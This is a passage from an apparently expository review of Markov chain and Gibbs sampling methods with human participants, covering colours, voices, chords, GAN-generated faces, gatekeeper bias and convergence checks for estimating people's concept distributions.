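Ratings of colours have the same weakness as ratings of happy faces. The most typical example scores highest, so a chain that correctly includes greenish or pale lemons is rated lower. GSP's higher ratings could therefore mean only that it samples the most typical colours, and that MCMCP represents the variation better.

To test this, Harrison and colleagues used their benchmark of 4,000 randomly chosen colours, which had about 16,800 ratings, or about 2,100 per word. They estimated from the ratings how well each hue fitted "grass", "lavender", "lemon" and "strawberry", and compared these estimates with the hues in the chains after burn-in.

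MCMCP's samples formed extra peaks at the wrong hues, such as red for grass, orange for lavender and blue for lemon. More exploration alone should have produced a broader peak around the right hue. GSP's samples were closer to the ratings, and aggregation narrowed them to a single sharp peak per word.

This is a good answer to the claim that MCMCP lost only because it explored more, but it doesn't establish that GSP gets the spread right. The researchers compared the curves by eye, only for hue and only for half the words, and they say future work should measure how similar the full distributions are. The ratings are also an uncertain benchmark, because nobody knows how a rating of 3 out of 4 translates into a probability. With a different conversion, the same ratings could match a narrower or wider distribution.

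The misplaced peaks are probably also due to the short chains. With five chains per word, one still stuck among the blues would supply a fifth of the samples for "lemon". Thirty choices are very few for MCMCP, whose burn-in alone took 250 trials in the animal experiment. The colour study shows convincingly that GSP gives better results after 30 steps, but it doesn't show which method would describe the spread better if both ran until they had settled.

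### Sad voices and pleasant chords

Colour has only three dimensions, so Harrison and colleagues also tried GSP on speech, using seven. They started with one woman's recordings of three emotionally neutral sentences. The sliders changed a sentence's duration, the height, range and downward slope of its pitch, its hoarseness, and the speed and depth of variations in loudness. Studies of emotional speech often rely on actors, whose performances may be stereotyped, but here the listeners produced the emotion themselves by adjusting the recordings.

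Each of 110 participants worked on one emotion (anger, happiness or sadness) and completed two chains alone. Each chain had 21 steps, or three cycles through the seven dimensions. The resulting sad speech was slow and hoarse, with little variation in pitch. Happy speech was faster and higher, with a wide pitch range. Angry speech was also fast and had a wide pitch range, but its pitch was low and fell steeply.

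When 161 new listeners rated the results on the four-point scale, the intended emotion scored about 0.9 points higher than the average of the other two. Nearly all of this improvement came in the first cycle. Repeating the experiment with each chain passing between people gave similar voices and ratings. Participants' memories of their own earlier answers therefore don't seem to have distorted the chains much, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to sample one person's concept.

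The samples also contain information that would be lost by averaging them into one voice. In sad speech, sentences that took longer to say tended to be hoarser (a correlation of .28), while in angry and happy speech the correlation was close to zero. We can't tell from this whether each listener connects slowness with hoarseness in sad voices, or whether some listeners imagine sadness as slow and hoarse and others imagine it as neither.

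All the speech chains started from the unaltered recordings, because random settings often sounded unrealistic. This was sensible, but it weakens the usual check for convergence. Chains that start in the same place can resemble one another because they have converged or because they haven't moved far from the starting point.

The chord experiment is a better test of whether GSP can describe a concept with many peaks. Each chord had three tones, and the two sliders set how far the upper tones were above the lowest, from 0.5 to 11 semitones (a semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano). The sliders moved continuously, so participants could choose intervals that can't be played on a piano. A group of 134 people ran 50 chains of 40 steps each, trying to make every chord as pleasant as possible.

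The samples nevertheless gathered near whole numbers of semitones, where the notes of the Western scale lie. There were peaks at familiar chords, such as the major triad (upper tones at 4 and 7 semitones) and another arrangement of it (3 and 8). Few samples had intervals of 1 or 6 semitones, which Western listeners tend to find harsh. In a separate test, 168 people rated chords from the highest peaks as more pleasant than the raw samples.

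Individual chains made large leaps and did not settle on one chord. A chain could get from the major triad to the other arrangement in two moves, by way of the minor triad at 3 and 7. The computer passed on a single response at each step, so no averaging pulled the chain towards one place. GSP without aggregation can therefore find many peaks in one concept, at least in two dimensions and where common chords lie between the peaks.

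The positions of those peaks depend on the sounds the researcher uses. *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms and suggest perceptual origins* (Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) combined GSP with large rating studies, collecting 235,440 judgements across 23 experiments. For ordinary tones, ratings of two-note chords had a peak at 12.04 semitones, almost exactly an octave. When the researchers spread out the overtones within each note, the peak moved to 12.78 semitones. A distribution of pleasant chords therefore describes people's preferences for chords made of particular tones, so the description of the stimulus space should include those tones.

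### Later uses

Other researchers have since used the method for singing, visual patterns and artificial voices. *Gibbs Sampling with People* also included faces generated by a neural network. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) used no slider. Its participants saw a four-by-four board of red and blue tiles with one tile covered, and chose its colour so that a very simple rule could describe the board. The next person got the completed board with a different tile covered, and one pass through all 16 tiles produced one sample.

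In *Using Gibbs Sampling with People to characterize perceptual and aesthetic evaluations*, Van Geert and Jacoby (2024) asked British participants to make grids of coloured shapes look ordered, complex, pleasant or interesting. In the first experiment, 98 people adjusted the colour, shape and size of all the elements together. They favoured blue for both order and pleasantness, squares for order, and circles for pleasantness.

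The researchers repeatedly split the data in half and estimated the distribution from each half. The estimates agreed well, with average reliabilities of .79 to .90, so the results were repeatable. But both halves would share any bias the procedure introduced, which is why Van Geert and Jacoby recommend confirming such findings with experiments that don't use chains.

A second experiment let 195 people set the colour, shape and size of alternate elements separately, which doubled the number of dimensions to six. The chains were twice as long, but some estimates were less stable. For the differences between neighbouring elements that people found pleasant, the average reliability was .68, with a plausible range of .47 to .83.

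## What happens when a neural network supplies the stimuli?

A participant can change a colour's hue or a voice's pitch with a slider, but a photograph has no ready-made controls of this kind. A small colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. Changing these numbers at random mostly adds speckle. Turning a frown into a smile takes a coordinated change to hundreds of pixels, which random changes will practically never produce. A chain for "happy" would therefore keep showing the same face with added speckle.

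Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, avoided this problem by using a generator, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. Their generators came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). During training, the generator makes pictures from random lists while a second network learns to tell them from real photographs, and both improve through this competition. After training, most lists produce a fairly plausible picture, and similar lists tend to produce similar pictures. The set of possible lists, called the latent space, can serve as the stimulus space of an MCMCP experiment. The computer then randomly changes the list instead of the pixels.

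### From faces to fire hydrants

The first test used a generator trained on Asian faces. Fifty participants made 64 choices each, which took about five minutes. Their choices steered chains towards "male", "female", "happy" and "sad". Half of the proposals were small steps and half were large. Each participant continued the chains from where the previous one had stopped.

For comparison, the researchers collected the same number of choices with classification images, a form of reverse correlation in which every trial shows two new random faces. The average "happy" face from the chains had a full smile, while the one from the older method barely showed its teeth. When 30 people chose between the averages, they strongly preferred those from the chains, even when the older method had twice as many trials.

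The second experiment was much more ambitious. Its generator, BiGAN, had been trained on 1.2 million varied photographs, and 650 people used it to sample ten categories, from birds to fire hydrants. Each category had four chains of about 1,040 choices each, for a total of 41,600 choices.

People accepted about half of the proposals, which Peterson and colleagues describe as near the usual goal. But someone who guessed on every trial would also accept about half. Under Barker's rule, a settled chain's average acceptance rate is at most half, and it reaches half only when both pictures on each trial fit the word equally well. Participants may therefore have found the two pictures hard to tell apart on many trials.

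### Sorting real photographs

To test whether the samples were useful outside the generator, the researchers downloaded about 500 photographs per category from Flickr. BiGAN includes a network that does the reverse of the generator, turning a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers used it to place each photograph in the latent space, where they tried to sort it into one of five categories.

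They tried two rules based on the chains. One picked the category whose average sample was closest to the photograph. The other fitted a whole distribution to each category's samples and picked the category that gave the photograph the highest probability. The older method provides only an average. These are the percentages of photographs that each rule sorted correctly:

| Category | Chains, average | Chains, distribution | Older method, average |
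|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| Body of water | 28 | 31 | 30 |
| Fish | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| Flower | 57 | 44 | 24 |
| Landscape | 67 | 73 | 52 |
| All five | 37 | 38 | 30 |
| Bottle | 15 | 25 | 28 |
| Car | 32 | 56 | 62 |
| Fire hydrant | 11 | 26 | 15 |
| Person | 77 | 19 | 12 |
| Television | 73 | 50 | 13 |
| All five | 42 | 35 | 26 |

Guessing would score 20%, so the chains clearly captured something about the categories, and more than the older method did. But the scores for individual categories are erratic. The 77% for people may not mean much, because a rule that labelled every photograph "person" would score 100% in that category and 20% overall.

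Another bad sign is that the fitted distributions did worse than the averages in the second group. A good estimate of a concept's distribution contains all the information in the average and more, so it should sort photographs at least as well.

Peterson and colleagues hoped that knowledge of this kind would provide a "ground-truth benchmark" for machine learning. These samples fall far short of that, because a benchmark has to be more reliable than the models it evaluates. A rule that recognises 1% of fish photographs would count a good model as wrong nearly every time the model recognised a fish.

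People can presumably recognise most of those fish, so the low scores are weak evidence about the human concept. The chains may have been too short, the generator may draw fish badly, or BiGAN may put real photographs in the wrong part of its latent space. Building the same two rules from photographs that people had labelled would help narrow this down. If those rules also scored around 40%, the latent space would be the main problem, and collecting more human choices wouldn't help much.

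Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the samples have the right spread, because sorting photographs correctly only requires the right category to rank above the other four.

### Ten sliders for a face

Harrison and colleagues used a better generator, StyleGAN, and narrowed the subject to faces. StyleGAN was trained on a large set of portraits from Flickr and makes faces that look like photographs. Its latent space still has far too many dimensions for people to adjust one by one, so the researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the faces vary most. They kept the top ten and made each a slider running from two standard deviations below the average to two above.

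A total of 293 Americans used these sliders to make faces match the words "attractive", "fun", "intelligent", "serious", "trustworthy" and "youthful". Each word had three chains of 50 steps, enough to go through the ten sliders five times. Five people responded at each step, and the computer passed their average to the next step. Averaging narrows the spread of the samples.

Another 179 Americans rated the faces, and each face received about 52 ratings. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first ten steps, during which each slider moved once. The faces kept changing after that, but they didn't fit the words noticeably better. "Trustworthy" worked least well, and Harrison and colleagues suggest that trustworthiness is a particularly subjective judgement.

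The choice of sliders made a large difference. When the researchers replaced the top ten directions with those ranked 71 to 80, the chains for "attractive" did poorly, because the lower-ranked directions hardly change how a face looks.

The faces also reflected what StyleGAN had learned from its training photographs. The researchers had people judge the age, gender and other features of 300 training photographs, 300 random StyleGAN faces, 300 random faces made with only the ten sliders, and 108 faces from the chains. In the training photographs, men looked slightly older than 30 on average and women slightly younger. This gap was already wider in the random StyleGAN faces, before the researchers reduced the space to ten dimensions.

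A gap like this can create a gender bias that no participant has. Suppose people find younger faces more attractive and don't care about gender. If the slider that makes a face younger also makes it more feminine, the chain for "attractive" will drift towards women. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* notes that the directions found by this kind of analysis are often entangled in this way.

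Several such links could have affected the results. Men in the images were more likely to wear glasses and formal clothes, both of which were associated with "intelligent" in the chains. Women were more likely to smile, which was associated with "attractive" and "fun". In one version of the experiment, every chain that US participants steered towards "intelligent" ended on a white man. This could reflect a stereotype about white men, a stereotype about glasses, or the faces that StyleGAN makes most readily.

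The generator can affect the samples even when every slider changes just one feature. Suppose three quarters of the faces in the space are white, and participants judge "fun" without regard to ethnicity. About three quarters of the samples will then be white. Harrison and colleagues compared the chains with random faces from the same space, which guards against mistaking this proportion for a preference. They advise treating results from generators as exploratory and confirming them with experiments that don't use the generator.

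### What the generator cannot draw

A more serious problem is that people can choose only from the pictures they see, so the human reference can't contain anything the network is unable to generate.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* that generators can leave out whole kinds of object without any visible fault in the image. They ran a program that labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, and compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. When the GAN was trained on photographs of churches, people, cars and fences took up less space in its images than in the real ones. They then took photographs that contained these objects and searched for the closest match the later layers of the generator could produce. The matches showed the church without the large figures in front of it.

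A participant can't tell from a neat picture of a church with no fence that the network omits fences, though they might have noticed a smudged one. Asking new people to rate the samples doesn't help either, since they can confirm that the picture looks like a church but have no reason to think of the churches that never appeared.

Generators have improved greatly. On a measure of how much the objects in generated bedrooms differ from those in real ones, three successive GANs scored 428, 85 and 23. The last of these, StyleGAN, still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. More recent text-to-image models can draw a far wider range of things than any of the three.

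A chain can explore only the part of a generator's range that its sliders control. The Gibbs-sampling study of vision-language models used FLUX, a text-to-image model. The researchers trained 64 candidate sliders for each subject and picked ten whose effects they could recognise. FLUX may be able to draw a fence, but if none of the ten sliders adds one, the chain will probably never show it. The study lists this as a limitation, since the chain cannot reveal any concept that the latent space lacks or represents poorly.

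The generator's limits matter most when researchers use the samples to check another model, because the generator and the model may have learned from similar photographs. If both were trained only on photographs of white wedding dresses, participants who would accept a red one never get the chance to choose it. The human samples then contain only white dresses, as do the model's, and the model passes the check even though it lacks part of the human concept.

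### Letting a network screen the proposals

In a latent space with many dimensions, participants spend much of their time rejecting poor proposals. Some researchers therefore also use a network as a gatekeeper, which screens the proposals so that participants see mainly the ones it rates as likely.

Yan and colleagues developed this idea for facial expressions, using a variational auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and rebuild the images from them. According to MathPsych's *Mental Representation* (2024), the network supplied a space of only three dimensions and rejected less useful trials before anyone saw them. The experiment, with 90 participants, compared this procedure with ordinary MCMCP in the same three-dimensional space and in an older space with 157 dimensions. The version with filtered trials converged fastest, generally in fewer than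 200 trials. That took about ten minutes, according to *Quickly recovering comprehensive individual mental representations of facial affect*, which makes it practical to sample one person's concept in a single session. The smaller space can't explain the whole gain, because one of the slower versions used it too.

However, a gatekeeper can also change the distribution that the chain settles into. Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026), in *PriorProbe*, a method for personalising neural networks, work out how. Let P(x) be the participant's concept distribution and G(x) the probability that the gatekeeper proposes face x, whatever the current face is. The participant still chooses by Barker's rule. If π is the distribution that the chain settles into, detailed balance requires that

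π(x) · G(x*) · P(x*) / (P(x) + P(x*)) = π(x*) · G(x) · P(x) / (P(x) + P(x*))

The denominators are the same and cancel, leaving

π(x) / π(x*) = P(x)G(x) / (P(x*)G(x*))

So the chain samples from P times G, rescaled to sum to one. When every face is equally likely to be proposed, G also cancels and the chain samples from P.

Suppose there are only three happy faces: a grin, a gentle smile and a laugh. A participant's concept distribution is .5, .3 and .2, but the gatekeeper proposes them with probabilities of .2, .2 and .6, perhaps because its training photographs were full of people laughing:

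| Face | P | G | P × G | Share of samples | Share ÷ G, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grin | .5 | .2 | .10 | .36 | .5 |
| Gentle smile | .3 | .2 | .06 | .21 | .3 |
| Laugh | .2 | .6 | .12 | .43 | .2 |

The laugh was the participant's least typical happy face, but it is now the most common sample. To check this, suppose we run 280 chains, with 100 on the grin, 60 on the gentle smile and 120 on the laugh. About 17 chains move from the grin to the laugh, because the gatekeeper proposes the laugh 60% of the time and the participant picks it with probability .2/.7. About 17 also move from the laugh to the grin, because the gatekeeper proposes the grin 20% of the time and the participant picks it with probability .5/.7.

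The chain can also settle into P times G when the gatekeeper filters random proposals instead of making its own. This happens if the gatekeeper accepts or rejects each proposal using a rule that would sample from G on its own, and the participant then chooses between the faces that get through.

Ordinary Metropolis–Hastings can correct for asymmetric proposals by adjusting the probability of accepting each one, but a participant can't make this correction because she doesn't know how often the gatekeeper would have proposed either face.

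The effect is a particular problem if the gatekeeper resembles the model the researchers want to check. One way to measure the overlap between two distributions is to add up the smaller of the two probabilities for each face. In the example, P and G overlap by 60%, but the samples and G overlap by 83%. A researcher who mistook the samples for the human concept would greatly overestimate how much people agree with the network.

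Gatekeepers are less of a problem when we compare people with each other. If everyone has the same gatekeeper, each person's samples contain the same factor G, which cancels when we take the ratio of how often two people's chains visit the same face. The method is therefore well suited to studying individual differences, as Yan and colleagues did.

### Dividing the network out

The last column of the table suggests weighting each sample by 1/G as a remedy. In the example, this restores the participant's distribution exactly. Yan and colleagues apply the same weighting to the emotion labels in *PriorProbe*.

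It works less well when the gatekeeper almost never proposes something the participant would accept. With the same participant but G set to .6, .399 and .001, the laugh would appear about once in every 2,100 samples. Its correct estimate is still 20%, but in a session of 1,000 trials it would probably not appear, and the estimate would be zero. If it appeared once, its weight of 1,000 would raise the estimate to about 34%, and a second appearance would raise it to about 51%. If G is exactly zero for a face, that face never appears, and no weight can correct for its absence.

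Reweighting therefore corrects well only for a mild gatekeeper, although a strict one saves participants more time. Mixing in some proposals from the whole space would keep G from getting too close to zero, as long as the weights account for the mixture. Neither method helps with faces that the generator can't draw, because they aren't in the space.

### Trying another generator

A second generator can show which results depend on the first. Harrison and colleagues repeated the face experiment with a version of StyleGAN trained on painted portraits from the website WikiArt. The final faces looked like paintings, but the researchers thought they still fitted the six adjectives. The method evidently doesn't depend on one set of photographs, although this was an illustration, and the researchers didn't measure how closely the two sets of results agreed.

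A slider in one generator has no counterpart in another, so to measure that, researchers would have to compare the faces on features that people can judge in both, such as age or smiling. If "intelligent" faces wore glasses in both sets, researchers could be more confident that the link came from the participants. But two generators can share a bias. For example, glasses might go with age or formal dress in both painted portraits and photographs. The generators would need to be trained on collections that differ in the suspect feature.

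### Using real photographs

Hsu and colleagues' discrete version of MCMCP uses no generator. Its chains move along links between photographs that a computer has measured as similar. The links keep the proposals symmetric, so errors in the similarity measure, unlike a gatekeeper's, slow a chain down without changing the distribution it converges to, as long as the chain can still reach every photograph.

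That condition can easily fail. The researchers filtered their face photographs for edges at different sizes and angles, reduced the results to 50 numbers per photograph, and linked the photographs whose numbers were closest. With about 16 links per photograph, all 1,271 were connected. With about six, the largest connected group contained only 1,216. The chains ran only on that group, so the other 55 faces could never appear, however happy or sad they looked.

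The method also works on a much more varied collection. In another experiment by Hsu and colleagues, 90 participants chose which of two images better represented spring, summer, autumn or winter. The 4,000 images were linked by their colours and local visual features. Each season had three chains of 1,000 choices. Over time, chains for the same season became more alike in their mix of colours, and they were typically more alike than chains for different seasons. This suggests that the chains were moving towards the right parts of the collection. But they can't have explored all of it, since each season had only 3,000 choices for 4,000 images.

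Using real photographs avoids the limits of what a network can generate, but a photo collection has gaps too. The researchers found the season images by searching Google and Flickr for phrases such as "autumn season" and keeping the top 500 results from each. Someone who pictures autumn as a wet street in the dark could choose that image only if a search engine had ranked it highly. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the proportions of a collection matter. If it has mostly young women and old men, samples of typical male and female faces may differ more in age than in features related to gender.

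Comparisons between groups are safer, as with gatekeepers. In a third experiment, people saw two words at a time from a list of 160, divided equally among five moral themes, and chose the one more relevant to morality. Words about purity made up 41% of the choices made by 52 conservatives and 21% of those made by 131 liberals. Liberals more often chose words about fairness (29%, compared with 19% for conservatives) and harm (27%, compared with 15%). A different list might well have given different percentages, but both groups chose from the same one, so its make-up alone can't explain the difference between them.

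## Do the samples show what people have in mind?

Nobody can observe the true distribution of "strawberry" in someone's head, so it is hard to know whether a chain's samples match it. Sanborn and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching people new categories. They knew which distribution each participant had learned from, so they could check whether the chains reproduced it.

### Fish from a farm

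The categories were two kinds of cartoon fish that differed only in height. Ocean fish were equally likely to be any height from about 2.6 to 5.8 cm. The heights of farmed fish followed a bell curve with a mean of 4.19 cm and a standard deviation of 0.39 cm. On each training trial, the participant saw one fish, guessed where it came from and learned the answer. After 120 of these trials, participants alternated between blocks of 60 MCMCP choices and more training. For each MCMCP choice, they picked which of two fish came from the farm. Each person made 240 of these choices, split among three chains that started at a short, a medium and a tall fish.

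The researchers tried three wordings of the question, each with 12 people, and dropped the first 20 choices from every chain. For all three wordings, the mean and standard deviation of the samples did not differ significantly from those of the farmed fish. Groups of 12 are too small to reveal modest errors, but the chains recovered the centre of the category and roughly its width.

On 69% of trials, the samples also correctly predicted which of the two kinds the same people would sort a single fish into, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the two kinds overlap, even the best possible prediction would be right only about 75% of the time if participants knew both distributions perfectly and chose each kind in proportion to its probability.

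In a second experiment, 50 people each learned one of four farms, with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 3.1 or 1.3 mm. The samples reflected both differences. Their means were accurate, but their standard deviations tended to be too large. Noisy choices could explain this, because a choice parameter γ of ½ makes a bell-shaped category about 41% wider. But noisy choices should also have widened the category in the first experiment, and they didn't.

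Sanborn and colleagues therefore suspect that people couldn't see the heights precisely. Perceptual noise of 1.3 mm would widen a standard deviation of 1.3 mm to 1.8 mm, but a standard deviation of 3.9 mm only to 4.1 mm. Such noise could also make a narrow colour concept look wider than it is. A language model that reads colours as exact codes doesn't have this noise, so its concept could look narrower than a person's even if the two were identical.

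The researchers discarded 10 of the 50 participants, eight of them because their chains never crossed. So 80 choices per chain were too few for about one person in six, even with one dimension and a newly taught category.

### When one choice affects the next

In a pilot, participants did all their training at the beginning. One participant's three chains met and then drifted up and down together, which suggests that the fish in the choices were changing the person's idea of a farmed fish. Mixing training with the choices seemed to prevent this. That remedy isn't available for a word like "trustworthy", and drift is much harder to spot when stimuli vary in many ways. But a familiar concept is probably more stable than one learned minutes earlier.

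Participants may also remember which stimulus they picked last time and favour it, or get bored with it and favour the new one. Sanborn and colleagues model this by supposing that a participant ignores the category on a fraction η of trials, and on those trials picks the new stimulus with probability β:

a(x*; x) = ηβ + (1 − η) · p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x))

If she always sticks with the old stimulus on those trials (β = 0), every move becomes rarer by the same factor, so the chain is slower but settles into the same distribution. If she always picks the new one (β = 1), the distribution becomes flatter. With strawberry probabilities of .6 for red, .3 for pink and .1 for green, always picking the new stimulus on one trial in ten would change the samples to about .54, .32 and .14. In the researchers' simulations of a distribution with two peaks, the peaks stayed roughly in place but became wider,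 even when half the choices were biased.

They recommend switching between several chains and categories so that participants don't keep seeing the same few stimuli. Passing the chain to a new person at every step prevents this more thoroughly, but then the samples no longer describe one person.

### Have the chains settled?

Once chains have settled, they all visit the same range of fish, so they must eventually cross. Crossing is a simple check in one dimension, but it doesn't prove that the chains have settled, because two chains can cross on their way to different places. Colours and faces vary in more than one dimension, so researchers need a measure of how much the chains still differ.

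The usual one is the Gelman–Rubin ratio, written R̂. Suppose each chain has n samples. Let W be the average variance within a chain and M the variance of the chains' averages. Then

R̂ = √(V / W), where V = W(n − 1)/n + M

Suppose three chains for "strawberry" have 24 samples each, and lightness has a standard deviation of 5 within each chain, so W is 25. If the chains' average lightnesses are 40, 50 and 60, M is 100 and R̂ is about 2.2. If the averages are 49, 50 and 51, M is 1 and R̂ is about 1.0. Zhu and colleagues follow the common convention of accepting an R̂ of 1.1 or less.

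A low ratio can still be misleading. If every chain for "apple" has reached the reds and none has reached the greens, the chains will agree with each other but miss part of the concept. Hue also needs a circular measure of variance, since 355 and 5 degrees are nearly the same red but ordinary variance treats them as 350 degrees apart.

A few dozen choices are often too few for MCMCP because a chain that starts far from the concept gets almost no guidance. Suppose a chain for "lemon" starts at a blue, 180 degrees from yellow. Neither colour on the screen looks like a lemon, so the participant chooses more or less at random and the hue wanders. If a typical move is 30 degrees, as in the colour experiment by Harrison and colleagues, the hue will be about 30 × √n degrees from its starting point after n moves, so it needs about 36 moves to cover 180 degrees. A random choice accepts the proposal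 only half the time, so 36 moves take about 72 choices, more than twice the 30 in each of the experiment's chains.

The problem is worse when the distribution has separate peaks. Sanborn and colleagues suggested using an existing technique that runs extra chains on flattened versions of the distribution, where the gaps between peaks are easier to cross, and occasionally swaps states between chains. With people, this would mean deliberately making some choices noisier, perhaps through instructions or rewards. They did not test the idea.

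### Getting more from each choice

León-Villagrá, Otsubo and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with people*, repeated the experiment on apples, oranges and grapes with eight new people, who each made about 6,000 choices. The researchers calculated a version of R̂ that covers all six dimensions together, and dropped early samples up to the cutoff that gave the lowest value. It still averaged 1.89. This version is stricter than the ordinary ratio because it uses the combination of dimensions on which the chains differ most, but 1.89 is still far above 1.1.

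They also estimated the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be as informative as the correlated ones in the chains. The eight people's 16,008 choices about apples were as informative as about 185 independent samples, which is one for every 87 choices and about 23 per person. If red made up 30% of someone's concept of an apple, an estimate of that share from 23 independent samples would have a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points.

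León-Villagrá and colleagues then tried to shorten the sessions by having each new participant continue the previous person's chains. Another 123 people worked for about 15 minutes each and produced eight more full sets of choices. R̂ fell to 1.34, still above the usual limit, and the effective sample sizes were similar.

The two versions gave very similar distributions, and both closely matched those from the original experiment. New raters also found the fruit from both about equally convincing. This suggests that the group results are repeatable. The main exception was grapes, for which the chains from the eight individuals had several peaks, some for oblong grapes, while the linked chains had a single peak for round ones. A few of the eight may have pictured oblong grapes, and linking may have hidden this kind of difference. Short sessions are particularly useful with children, whose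 ideas of fruit León-Villagrá, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) later studied with MCMCP, but children of the same age can also differ a lot in what they know.

Another approach is to ask people where the chain should go. Blundell, Sanborn and Griffiths (2012), in *Look-Ahead Monte Carlo with People*, taught online workers to recognise "golden" rectangles, whose height is 1.618 times their width. These rectangles lie along a line in the space of widths and heights, and random proposals often fall off it. In the look-ahead method, participants see animations of the current rectangle changing in different directions on every second trial. They pick the animation that looks golden for longest, and the computer then proposes a rectangle in that direction.

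Participants accepted 46% of these proposals, compared with 38% in ordinary MCMCP. The median error in the ratio of height to width fell from 0.72 to 0.52, which is still about a third of the correct value. But the median effective sample size also fell, from 11 to 5 per chain of 100 trials. In half of the trials, participants only chose a direction, and successive rectangles were more alike. Look-ahead therefore helped people find good examples but provided less information about how much the examples vary.

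Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, changed the analysis so that responses are useful even if the chain hasn't settled. More than 1,200 participants filled in missing links in networks, such as friendships between students or trails between nature sites, and the computer hid other links before showing the result to the next person. The usual analysis would discard the early responses and treat the later ones as samples. Bravo-Hermsdorff instead looked for the distribution that best explained all the responses, given what each participant had seen.

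The same idea could work for MCMCP, since a choice between two blues gives information about their relative strengths wherever the chain is. But the researcher has to decide beforehand what kinds of distribution are possible. If the chosen family allows only one peak, the analysis will find one peak, even for a concept that has several, such as apples.

### When several people share a chain

Linked chains, and most slider chains, combine people who may have different concepts. Suppose two people take turns at random in an MCMCP chain with three colours, and the computer proposes each of the other two colours equally often. Person A has a firm idea that strawberries are red, and person B finds all three colours equally good:

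| | Red | Pink | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | .80 | .10 | .10 |
| Person B | .33 | .33 | .33 |
| Average of A and B | .57 | .22 | .22 |
| Shared chain | .53 | .23 | .23 |

When the chain is on red and the computer proposes pink, A accepts 11% of the time and B 50%, for an average of 31%. When the chain is on pink and the computer proposes red, A accepts 89% of the time and B 50%, for an average of 69%. The chain therefore spends about 2.3 times as long on red as on pink (69/31). This result matches neither person and is flatter than their average.

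The error can be larger when people disagree. If A still gives red .8 but B gives green .8, and both give the other two colours .1 each, their average for pink is .10, but the shared chain spends 18% of its time on pink because it passes through pink when moving between the two favourites.

Sliders can even produce stimuli that nobody has in mind. Suppose half the participants picture a dark red apple and the other half a pale green one, and everyone sets each slider to match their own picture. One person may set the hue to red and the next may set the lightness to pale. In the long run, dark red, pale green, pale red and dark green apples will each make up a quarter of the samples, so half the samples will be apples that no participant pictured. A researcher who saw only the samples might conclude that people don't connect an apple's hue with its lightness, even though every participant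 does.

In iterated learning, each person learns from examples that the previous person produced. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of learners with different expectations in *When extremists win*, and found that the learners with the most extreme biases systematically distorted the results. In the table, the distortion goes the other way, towards the person with the weaker preference. The size and direction of the error depend on the procedure, so there is no general correction for mixed chains.

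If each person makes enough choices before handing over the chain for it to settle into their own distribution, the pooled samples approach the average of those distributions. Participants in the linked fruit chains made about 390 choices each, but these were spread over nine chains, so each chain got only about 44 per person. That was probably too few, given how slowly those chains converged. The safest method is to run separate chains for each person and combine the samples afterwards, which also shows how much people differ.

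### Would the same person give the same samples again?

Person B in the table could also be someone who isn't paying attention, since guessing looks the same as finding every colour equally good. If person A guessed on half of the trials, A's own chain would settle at .53, .23 and .23.

Researchers try to exclude people who guess, but their tests can be lenient. Hsu and colleagues included 40 catch trials with an obvious answer in their experiments with faces and seasons, and required at least 27 correct. This rules out people who guess all the time, but someone who guessed on half of the trials and was right on the rest would average about 30 correct and pass about nine times in ten.

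Repeating trials tests consistency more directly. In most of their experiments, Harrison and colleagues repeated four to eight earlier trials at the end and paid a bonus of up to a dollar for consistent answers. They told participants only that the bonus depended on the quality of their responses. In the rectangle experiment, about 10% of the choices were repeats, but Blundell and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

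Participants can also be too consistent. Someone who picks red over orange 75% of the time should, if asked twice, give the same answer both times only 62.5% of the time. A participant who always repeats her answer may be attentive, but she isn't making the variable choices that MCMCP needs. Paying for quality may also encourage people to choose more consistently than usual, which would make their concepts look narrower.

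Studies that put the same people through a whole procedure twice, days or weeks apart, are hard to find. Most of the evidence on reliability concerns groups, such as the repeated fruit experiment and the split-half results for coloured grids. There is also little evidence on how one choice affects the next. Apart from simulations and the pilot with fish, it comes mainly from the speech experiment, in which chains gave similar results whether one person or several completed them. The evidence that samples are repeatable is therefore stronger for groups than for individuals.

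### Which comparisons with a model can we trust?

Even if the chains have settled and each comes from one attentive person, we still don't know the choice parameter γ. In the earlier example, a γ of 2 turned strawberry probabilities of .6, .3 and .1 into sample proportions of about .78, .20 and .02. That lowers the entropy from 1.30 bits to 0.86, so a model with exactly the same concept as the person would seem to have a much vaguer concept.

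The order of the colours doesn't change, so we can still check whether the model and the person have the same best example, whether both prefer pink to green, and whether their distributions peak in the same places. We need an estimate of γ to compare entropy, the exact probability of a colour, or how much two categories overlap. For example, people's cat regions took in 14% of the dog figures, but that percentage would probably have been different if the participants had chosen more or less consistently.

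More choices of the same kind can't provide that estimate. Someone with probabilities of .6, .3 and .1 and a γ of 2 makes the same choices, on average, as someone with probabilities of .78, .20 and .02 and a γ of 1. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by using a category they have taught, because they know its distribution and can see how closely the choices follow it. The first fish experiment suggests a γ of about 1. But γ may differ between people, tasks and levels of motivation, so researchers would need to measure it with the same participants and similar stimuli.

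Without an estimate of γ, researchers can allow for any value by raising the model's probabilities to different powers and finding the best match. Suppose the human samples are .6 red, .3 pink and .1 green. A model with probabilities of .47, .33 and .19 matches them almost perfectly once its probabilities are squared and rescaled, so the two may differ only in how consistently the person chose. A model with .6 for red, .1 for pink and .3 for green differs on the concept itself, because it gives green a higher probability than pink and no positive power can change that.

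## What happens when people and models go through the same procedure?

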